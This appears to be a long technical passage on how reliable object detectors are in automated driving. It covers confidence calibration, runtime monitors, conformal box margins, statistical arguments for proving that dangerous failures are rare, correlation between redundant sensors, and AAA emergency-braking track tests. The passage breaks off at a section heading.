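A detector's errors would do less harm if each came with a warning, because a car could then slow down, or a robot arm could stop, whenever the output was doubtful. The most obvious warning is the confidence score that the detector attaches to every bounding box, but the score helps only if it reflects how often the detector is right.

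### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is calibrated when its scores match its success rate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors working outside their training conditions, gives the usual example that about 80 per cent of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. If only 60 per cent are, the detector is overconfident.

Testers measure the mismatch with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its precision:

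D-ECE = Σ w × |s − p|,

where s is the bin's average confidence, p its precision and w its share of all boxes. Suppose a detector produces 100 boxes with scores around 0.9, of which 80 are real, and 100 with scores around 0.5, of which 45 are real. Its D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

A low D-ECE does not make the scores informative. If 70 per cent of a detector's boxes are correct and every box gets a score of 0.7, the calibration error is zero, but the scores do not help separate correct boxes from false ones. D-ECE is also an average, so it can hide where the scores are misleading. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that the error varied with the size of the box and grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb beside a car would appear.

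Developers can correct the scores after training, using labelled images kept out of the training set. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into scores. With two classes and T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the success rate observed for similar scores, adjusted so that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected score.

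In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on the camera detector PETR and the lidar detector SECOND. They fitted the corrections on ordinary nuScenes data and then measured D-ECE on other nuScenes data, with and without ten kinds of artificial corruption.

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
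| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Isotonic regression, separate for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Corruption more than doubled the error that remained after isotonic regression. Beemelmanns and colleagues say the corrected detectors are close to uncorrected ones under corruption. That fits temperature scaling on the camera but understates how much the class-by-class correction helped. Their own method also lowers a detection's score when it looks unlike the correct detections from training. This reduced the camera's error under corruption only slightly further, to 7.2 per cent.

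The corrections work less well under distribution shift because they were fitted to familiar images. Refitting them requires labelled images from the new conditions, which a car entering a fog bank does not have. Even good calibration would not restore the lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* summarises an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes, in which recalibration improved the scores but fog still made the detector locate objects less accurately. A perfectly calibrated detector could give a score of 0.4 to every pedestrian box it produced in fog, be correct for 40 per cent of them, and still miss half the pedestrians.

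### Objects without a score

A missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score, so if a detector misses ten more pedestrians, its D-ECE stays the same. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same shortcoming for three other calibration measures designed for detectors.

When a detector misses an object, it may still have produced a weak box that the software discarded. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) breaks down the 15,215 misses of a drone detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness. In 67.6 per cent of cases, the system had found the drone but scored it below the confidence threshold of 0.25. In another 21.7 per cent, the box scored high enough but overlapped the drone too little, and in 8.7 per cent the software had removed the box as a duplicate. Only 2.0 per cent of the missed drones had no overlapping box.

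A monitor with access to the discarded boxes could therefore find traces of many missed objects. It would also find many false detections, as in the night-time tests, where lowering the threshold produced dozens per image. The planner normally does not receive the discarded boxes.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can run an ensemble, a group of models that process the same image, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. The stop-sign experiments in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* use five detectors in this way. For each image, the program sets any of the five "stop sign" scores below 0.20 to zero, then calculates the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the mean. The table applies these steps to invented scores.

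| Situation | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models find the sign | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Two models miss it | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| All models miss it | 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| There is no sign | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement between the five models gives a clear warning when two of them miss the sign, but when all five miss it, the output is the same as for an empty road. The cut-off at 0.20 contributes to this by removing five weak detections of the sign, but without a cut-off the program would have to handle weak detections everywhere else in the image.

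Models all miss the same sign more often than they would if their errors were independent. If each of five models independently missed one sign in ten, all five would miss the same sign once in 100,000. But the five detectors in the stop-sign study were all trained on COCO, so a sign unlike anything in COCO is likely to be difficult for all of them. A parked van that hides the sign also affects them all equally.

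Ensembles of detectors are also difficult to use in practice because the software has to work out which boxes from different models belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six copies of each detector from different random starting points, grouped their boxes and averaged each group. The camera ensemble had a slightly higher calibration error than a single detector (9.1 against 8.6 per cent), and its mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2. The grouping often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. It also dropped any box that had no partner, so an object found by only one of the six models disappeared from the output, even though a warning system should flag that disagreement.

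### Recognising a degraded image

A monitor can also check whether the image is good enough to rely on, without using the predicted boxes. This works even when every prediction misses an object, because fog triggers a warning whether or not it hides a pedestrian.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. It condenses signals from several layers of a detector's network into a short list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a map. Training arranges these points by image quality. The program damages two different clean photographs, say of a kitchen and a street, with the same sequence of blur, noise or compression. It then adjusts the network so that their points move closer together, while the points for images with different damage move apart. Because the two photographs have different contents, the network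 can bring their points together only by responding to the damage.

The average position of clean images then serves as a reference point μ. For a new image at position z, the degradation score is

S = 1 − z·μ,

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Developers choose a limit for S from the scores of clean images, for instance so that 5 per cent of them exceed it. At 30 images per second that limit would still give 1.5 false alarms per second, so a vehicle would need to wait for several high scores in a row.

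Becker and colleagues measured how well different signals separate clean COCO images from artificially degraded ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one, so assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Warning signal | Mildest degradation | Strongest degradation |
|---|---|---|
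| Degradation score, with YOLOv10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ARNIQA, an image-quality model | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Detector confidence (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it was trained on artificially damaged images, though with different types of damage from those in the test, while confidence scores are not meant to measure image quality. If a detector still recognises everything in a slightly noisy picture, its confidence scores can reasonably stay high.

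Real weather was harder for the monitor. On Seeing Through Fog, a collection of driving images, its AUROC was 0.77 for dense fog, 0.79 for heavy rain and 0.69 for heavy snow. Adding artificial weather to the training raised these figures to 0.82, 0.87 and 0.72. Even with this training, the monitor ranked a clear image as worse than one with heavy snow more than a quarter of the time.

Becker and colleagues stress that the score does not predict whether the detector is wrong. A sharp photograph of a person in a bulky costume would get a good score even if the detector missed them. A new camera may also need a new limit.

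### Monitors that check the output

An external runtime monitor compares the detector's output with other information available to the vehicle. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes one that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar. It first uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking ability to calculate the area that matters for safety, and removes objects outside that area from both lists. It also discards readings that are too old, because the two sensors work at different rates. It then pairs objects across the two lists that have the same class and similar distance, width and height. If an object in either list has no match, the monitor reports an inconsistency, and the vehicle can switch to a more cautious mode.

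If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent, whether the road is empty or both sensors have missed a pedestrian. Like an ensemble, it cannot flag an object that all its sources have missed.

Aslam and colleagues tested the program in three scenes on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. It reported an inconsistency when only the lidar system detected a wooden dummy in front of the car. It reported consistency when the dummy stood outside the safety area, and when both systems detected a traffic light. These tests confirm that the program follows its rules, but they are little evidence of its value on a road, because nothing moved and there was no scene in which both systems failed. The two systems were also not fully independent, because both used the same type of detector, YOLO Nano, and took their distances from the lidar. Verified obstacle checks, which don't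 use learned recognition, would have less in common with the detector.

Other monitors use the detector's internal signals. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a small network to predict from these signals whether a camera detector had missed any object in an image. For the detector Faster R-CNN, AUROC was 0.84 on KITTI and 0.72 on the more varied BDD100K. The monitor overlooked 20 per cent of the images with a miss on KITTI and 3 per cent on BDD100K. The 3 per cent figure is hard to judge because a monitor can overlook few misses simply by raising the alarm most of the time, and the study does not report how often it raised false alarms.

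Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, do report false alarms for a similar monitor, which checks the lidar detector CenterPoint over four successive frames. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames from nuScenes. The monitor's AUROC was 0.70 with four frames and 0.69 with one.

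The detector's highest confidence score was worse than chance as a warning signal, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where the detector is also more likely to recognise at least one object with high confidence.

Their false-alarm rates make it possible to calculate what a user of the monitor would experience at different settings.

| Error frames caught | Frames with an alarm | Alarms that are false |
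|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 73% |
| 80% | 55% | 78% |
| 95% | 79% | 82% |

A monitor set to catch nearly every miss is hardly better than chance, since alarms raised at random would be false 85 per cent of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

### Boxes with a guaranteed margin

None of these signals comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one for a narrower question, which is how much a box must be enlarged to contain the whole object. It works with any detector and needs no retraining, but it does need calibration data, which are labelled images the detector was not trained on.

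Suppose a developer has 99 calibration objects that the detector found, and is willing to let 10 per cent of future objects stick out of their boxes. For each one, the developer measures how far the true box extends beyond the detected box on the left, right, top and bottom, and records the largest of the four distances as that object's error. The developer then enlarges every future box on all sides by the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 12 pixels, a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high becomes 64 wide and 124 high, which almost doubles its area.

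The reason for choosing the 90th is a simple argument about ranks. Add the next object the detector finds to the 99, making 100 in all. If that object comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, so the probability that the enlarged box contains the object is at least 90 per cent. For n calibration objects and an accepted error rate α, the developer uses the error with rank

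k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Under this formula, a stricter target requires more calibration objects. With eight objects and a 10 per cent target, k is 9, but there are only eight errors. A target of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 objects, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, applied the method to 1,395 images from 25 French railway lines. They calculated a separate margin for each side of the box, with a stricter target for each side so that all four together would meet the 10 per cent limit. Before the correction, 10.6 per cent of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. Adding a fixed number of pixels raised this to 92.1 per cent, and adding a percentage of the box's width and height raised it to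 89.4 per cent. The percentage version made the boxes 2.26 times as large on average.

These figures leave out every signal the detector missed, because there was no box to enlarge. This omission can be misleading. In a second study by the same group, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a version of YOLOv5 trained on railway images needed the smallest margins of any detector, with boxes enlarged to about 1.3 times their original width and height. This was partly because it reported few signals, mostly ones it could locate well.

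The ranking reversed when the researchers required a guarantee covering all signals, leaving no more than 10 per cent of those in an image uncovered on average. A box could now count as covering a missed signal if it was large enough to reach it. To meet the target, YOLOv5's boxes had to become about 13 times as wide and high, so a signal 20 pixels wide would get a box 260 pixels wide. Two detectors without railway training could not meet the target at any box size because they produced no boxes at all in too many images. The method gives no false guarantee in such cases, but enlarging boxes can't make up for so many missed signals.

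The method is better suited to aircraft landing, because the next step depends on having the whole object. A vision-based landing system crops the image to the runway, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found that two YOLO detectors scored 97 and 98 per cent on mAP, but only 0.8 and 1.3 per cent when a detection also had to contain the entire runway. A slightly tight box can cut off a corner while barely lowering the mAP score.

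With a target of 70 per cent, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, and the stricter score rose to between 53 and 57 per cent. The added margins averaged only 7 to 12 pixels per side. But a 70 per cent target would be far too low for landing an aircraft, and a higher one would need larger margins.

The guarantee is also an average over all the objects the system will encounter. Suppose 80 per cent of signals appear in daylight, where the enlarged boxes fully contain 97 per cent of them, and the rest appear at night, where the boxes fully contain 62 per cent. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90, so the system meets its target, but coverage for a train that runs only at night is 62 per cent. The developer could calculate a separate margin for night, but would need enough night-time calibration images.

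The argument about ranks fails if new objects differ from the calibration objects. If fog increases the detector's errors, the next error is more likely to be among the largest, and coverage falls below 90 per cent without any warning. Successive video frames cause a related problem, because ninety-nine pictures of the same signal provide little information about the next signal. The railway researchers therefore took images at least three seconds apart, and they note that the guarantee would have to be adapted to continuous video before a train could use it.

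### Who receives the warning

A warning's usefulness depends on who has to act on it. In a car without a supervising driver, the software has to respond by itself. Becker and colleagues suggest taking another image, processing it differently or switching to another model. A planner can also slow the car, leave more room or stop at the roadside. Software can make some use of a poor signal, because slowing slightly in a quarter of all frames may be acceptable if the alarms catch half the misses. A driver who received the same alarms would find nearly three in four of them false and would probably soon ignore them.

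A driver also needs time to respond to a warning. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict a miss in advance, and the AUROC for predictions 1.5 seconds ahead was almost as good as for the current frame (0.687 against 0.692), perhaps because many misses last that long. But 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres, is little time for someone who first has to look up and understand the problem. Timing also matters in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility, which covers the cars' warning of degraded camera performance.

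Without a warning, people do not seem to compensate well for a detector's misses. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people counted sea creatures in images with boxes already drawn on them. When the researchers removed half the boxes, the counts became significantly less accurate. People spent about as long on each image as they did when every creature had a box, even though the unmarked creatures were in plain view. Doubling the number of boxes by adding false ones made people less accurate and slower. The participants had no traffic to deal with and saw no uncertainty display, so the experiment does not show whether a display would have helped.

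An experiment on whether a display helps drivers has to compare what they do when the system is right with what they do when it is wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian in ten of 100 drives, drivers using one display might take over in eight of those ten and in 72 of the other 90. Both rates are 80 per cent, so the display has made drivers more cautious without helping them recognise when caution is needed. With another display, they might take over in eight of the ten but only five of the other 90, which brings their reliance much closer to the system's real reliability. Both displays might lower trust by the same amount on a questionnaire, and both would score the same on a count of prevented collisions.

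## Proving that dangerous failures are rare

Warnings can limit the harm from recognition errors, but a developer still has to show that the remaining dangerous errors are rare enough. The most direct evidence is a long test drive without one. Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of driving t hours without a failure is then e^(−rt). This falls to 5 per cent when rt = ln 20, which is about 3, so the test has to last

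t ≈ 3/r.

A test of about 3/r hours without a dangerous failure supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of dangerous failures is below r per hour. For a target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours (r = 10⁻⁷), the test takes 30 million hours, or about 34 years with a hundred cars driving day and night.

Exposing a bad system takes far less driving than proving that dangerous failures are rare. The academic lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested had about two severe misses per hour. At that rate, the chance of three hours without one is about 1 in 400.

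The figure of 95 per cent means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a car which has passed is safe. In an example from *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017), only 20 of 100 systems meet the target, and the test passes half of these and 5 per cent of the others. It therefore passes ten good systems and four bad ones, so 29 per cent of the approved systems miss the target.

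### After a failure or an update

One failure lengthens the required test from 30 million hours to 47 million, and two lengthen it to 63 million. Berk and colleagues warn that the developer must set the test length in advance. A developer who plans 30 million hours, sees a failure and keeps driving until the total hours are enough to pass gives an unsafe system extra chances. With one failure in the planned 30 million hours, the developer can claim only a failure rate below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

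Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the software. Strictly speaking, the count of hours driven then restarts at zero, because the earlier hours were driven with the old version. If 100 cars drive day and night but receive new software every month, each version is driven for about 73,000 hours. That is enough to claim less than one dangerous failure in 24,000 hours.

The rate r is an average over different weather, so Berk and colleagues require the test to contain each kind of weather in the same proportion as the car will meet in use. If it snows 5 per cent of the time, a test of 30 million hours needs 1.5 million hours of snow. Counting perception errors rather than crashes also requires a reliable record of what was on the road throughout the test.

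### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research institute RAND, contains the best-known version of this calculation. It estimates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the US. The table's results are all at 95 per cent confidence.

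| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, a car that really is 20 per cent better than human drivers would also have an 80 per cent chance of passing. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. If the cars were only 5 per cent better than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

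Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish a low death rate before a car goes on sale. They consider even their own figures optimistic, because they treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

The argument is much weaker for crashes and injuries, which happen often enough to count. Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Fleets have since grown, and researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. But these crash records come from cars already on the road, so they cannot justify the original decision to put the cars there.

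### Using evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about a car except its mileage. Bayesian statistics can include other evidence through a prior, which states how probable each failure rate is before the test and is updated as the miles accumulate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to automated cars. Evidence for the prior could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that engineers have verified.

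Few engineers could justify a complete prior, so the method requires only one statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". It then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. For a test without deaths, that prior assigns a 90 per cent probability to the car being exactly a hundred times safer than a human driver and a 10 per cent probability to it being only just less safe than one.

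The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because the worse car would have been more likely to kill someone. After n miles the odds have grown by a factor of

e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. Increasing the odds from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for prior confidence of 10 and 90 per cent, with two more rows calculated from the same formula.

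| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A developer who is already 95 per cent confident needs no test driving, so the argument depends on whether that prior confidence is justified. A co-author of this work accepts in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on initial confidence.

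The method becomes much stricter after a death. With 90 per cent prior confidence, the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. This is because the least favourable prior assigns the 90 per cent probability to a nearly perfect car. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence against the developer's prior belief.

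The same approach applies to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed to test a new car from scratch, because the developer of the new car started with 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold safety margin, while the updated car has only an 80 per cent chance of being no worse than its predecessor. The figures are the same for an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

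Even a prior meant to express ignorance affects how many error-free hours are needed. Berk and colleagues estimate a sensor's error rate as (x + 0.5)/t after x errors in t hours, where the 0.5 comes from a standard "uninformative" prior. For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they need 19.2 million error-free hours. Replacing 0.5 with 1 gives the classical figure of 30 million.

Some analysts instead count disengagements, when a test driver takes over, because these are much more frequent than crashes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. The 2020 paper recommends using forecasts from such trends to plan tests, but not to support safety claims. Drivers may take over less often because the software has improved, or because they trust it more.

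### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy seems to avoid the need for such large tests. Suppose a car has two detection channels, such as a camera and a lidar, and misses an object only if both channels miss it. If each channel misses one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object one time in a million. Showing that a channel misses fewer than one object in 1,000 takes a test of about 3,000 objects with no misses, whereas showing that a single channel misses fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million.

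The calculation changes if the channels tend to miss the same objects. With a miss rate of p for each channel and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that both channels miss an object is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times what it would be if the channels failed independently, although most people would call a correlation of 0.1 weak. When p is small, ρ is roughly the probability that the second channel misses an object that the first has missed, so here the second channel fails on about one in ten of the objects for which the car needs it.

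Berk and colleagues calculated the effect for three identical sensors that vote, so the system fails when at least two are wrong at the same time. The table shows how long each sensor must be driven without an error to support a target of 10⁻⁷ system failures per hour. The row for a correlation of 0.1 comes from a further calculation with their model.

| Correlation between the sensors' errors | Hours of error-free testing |
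|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 | about 5 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The 40-hour test is valid only if the developer can show that the correlation is practically zero, and Berk and colleagues expect that showing this will take more driving. In the example with two channels, suppose the developer wants to show that the second channel misses no more than 2 in 1,000 of the objects that the first has missed. This takes about 1,500 such objects, with the second channel missing none of them. The first channel misses only one object in 1,000, so the car has to encounter about 1.5 million objects. Testing the two channels together for the same joint miss rate, 2 in a million, takes just as many, so testing the correlation separately doesn't reduce the driving needed.

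A developer can save effort by deliberately causing the first channel's misses on a test track or in simulation, if these resemble the misses that occur on the road. *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) proposes setting requirements for each sensor and combining road tests with proving grounds and simulation. The paper concludes that this could "potentially" make the effort feasible.

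### How often detectors miss the same object

An October 2026 study, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provides data for checking the independence assumption. It ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its results.

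| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but the correlation remains within every distance band. It is weakest close to the car, where both detectors miss the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The same correlation would matter much more for better detectors. If each missed only one object in 1,000 and the correlation were still 0.16, joint misses would be about 160 times as frequent as they would be under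 independence. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same at such low miss rates.

The miss rates look alarming because they include distant and hidden objects and count misses at single moments rather than over whole encounters. A detection also had to overlap the real object when viewed from above, so a camera detector that found a pedestrian but got the distance wrong could be counted as missing them.

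Using several different detectors on the same camera image also leaves many shared errors. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested this on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. It counted missed objects and false detections, and calculated the average share of objects that every detector got wrong.

| Number of detectors | Different models, same camera | Same model, different camera positions |
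|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If five detectors each had an error rate of 19.4 per cent and erred independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.03 per cent of objects. The true overlap in errors may be even greater than the table suggests, because each added detector contributes its own false detections. These increase the total number of objects, and the detectors that did not report them are counted as having handled them correctly.

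Adding a second model reduced shared errors about as much as adding four more cameras within 60 centimetres to either side of the first. The models need to differ in design. Two versions of YOLO shared errors on 15.6 per cent of objects, whereas FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, did so on 7.1 per cent.

These percentages show what a rule for combining the detectors could achieve if it always picked the one that was right. Real voting rules achieved much less. The best combination in the main experiment, which required at least two of four models to agree, reached an mAP of 0.609, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet, one of the four, by itself.

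### Checking a neural detector with geometry

Another approach is to add a much simpler detector whose limits engineers can calculate. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs one alongside the ordinary driving software. It uses lidar to detect obstacles but doesn't classify them, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is.

The lidar sends out columns of beams at fixed angles. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land at almost the same height. If a beam hits an upright surface, the line from the previous point to the new one is steep. The program marks a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. From the sensor's height and the beam angles, Bansal and colleagues can calculate the smallest obstacle that the program is certain to detect at each distance. For the main lidar on Waymo's recording cars, that obstacle is less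 than half a metre high at any distance up to 75 metres.

The program compares its obstacles with the neural detector's objects. If the neural detector has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the program overrides the driving software and brakes. This always prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle of the specified height if the car's speed stays below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

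where a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulated example, the obstacle is the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. With a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 seconds and D of about 21 metres, the limit is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. On a wet road that allows only a third of that deceleration, it would be about 37 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues checked the limit in 2,400 simulated runs with different speeds and distances. In some runs, they deleted the obstacle from the neural detector's output. Below the speed limit, the car did as well in these runs as a car that began braking immediately. It collided only when it had too little room to stop even with immediate braking.

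They also tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that 153 were due to inaccurate labels and that the program had detected the other ten objects in several pieces, which left no misses. By the rule at the start of this section, no misses among 7,565 objects supports a miss rate below about one in 2,500, but only if repeated views of the same object are treated as independent. The geometric proof, which does not depend on the number of scenes, is stronger evidence.

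The proof holds only if the beams return from every solid surface, which excludes very absorbent or transparent ones. Bansal and colleagues also estimate that dense fog could cut the lidar's range a hundredfold. The proof does not cover a child running towards the car's path, and it does not limit how often the program brakes unnecessarily. If the check and the main software depend on the same lidar, a lidar failure can affect both. Within these conditions, however, the proof is the kind of evidence that could justify high prior confidence in Zhao and colleagues' method.

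### Cameras alone or several sensors

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether the cars need sensors other than cameras. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach often point out that people drive by sight. This suggests that images can contain enough information to drive, but not that a particular network can extract it.

The October 2026 measurements give camera-only designs some support. The camera detector found 8.6 per cent of all objects when the lidar detector did not, including 16.8 per cent of traffic cones. This contribution grew as camera detectors improved, with an older one finding 6.4 per cent of pedestrians that the lidar detector missed and StreamPETR finding 13.7 per cent. Adding lidar also gives less protection than it would if camera and lidar errors were independent, and it creates conflicts that the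 software must resolve. A developer can instead reduce shared errors by running different models on the same images.

Running different models on the same image cannot recover what glare or darkness has removed from it, whereas lidar has its own light source. In the nuScenes comparison, the lidar detector found 42 per cent of the objects that the camera detector missed, while the camera detector found 22 per cent of those that the lidar detector missed. Detectors that combine the two sensors also scored higher overall. The four tested had an mAP between 67.3 and 72.1, compared with 55.0 for the camera detector and 65.5 for the lidar detector. The Perception Simplex guarantee also depends on lidar.

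On this evidence, a car with several types of sensor is less likely to miss an object than one with only cameras, but the gain is modest. If the car accepts every object that either detector reports, including the false detections of both, adding lidar to a camera reduces the miss rate from 53.6 to 31.2 per cent overall, and from 18.7 to 5.2 per cent within 10 metres. A manufacturer that multiplies the miss rates of its sensors is therefore claiming more than these measurements support. A camera-only manufacturer can't use redundancy between different types of sensor in its argument, so it depends more heavily on mileage, although the mileage required is the same whatever sensors the car carries.

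## Track tests of complete vehicles and robots

Buyers and insurers can put a finished car on a closed track with a dummy in its path and see whether it stops, even though they cannot inspect the car's detector or drive millions of miles to count its failures. Most independent tests of this kind examine automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

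*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring club AAA, describes a typical procedure. A low robotic platform carries a jointed adult dummy across the road at 5 km/h while a test driver approaches at 40 km/h. AAA times the platform so that the middle of the car's bumper will hit the dummy if the car doesn't slow down. The driver holds a steady speed until the car gives a warning, then lifts off the accelerator within half a second and does nothing else. AAA repeats any run in which the car strays more than 1.6 km/h from the target speed or 30 centimetres from the middle of the lane, and continues until it has at least five valid runs in each condition.

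The result of a track test depends on recognition, the decision to brake and the brakes themselves. AAA also recorded when each car warned and braked, which helps to separate these factors. At night, a Honda Accord hit the dummy at full speed without warning in two of five runs. In another run, it warned at 7 metres and hit the dummy at 18 km/h. In the other two, it warned at about 11 metres and avoided the dummy. The set-up was the same each time, so the same car can miss a pedestrian, react late or react in time in practically identical conditions.

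A Tesla Model 3 failed differently in daylight. It warned in all five runs, at 24 to 27 metres, so it had detected the danger, but it never applied automatic emergency braking. It slowed only because the electric motor brakes the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h, and missed it three times by 14 to 22 centimetres. At the recorded deceleration of 0.2 g, a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so the dummy must have walked clear in the three runs that AAA counts as avoided collisions.

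### Darkness and reflective clothing

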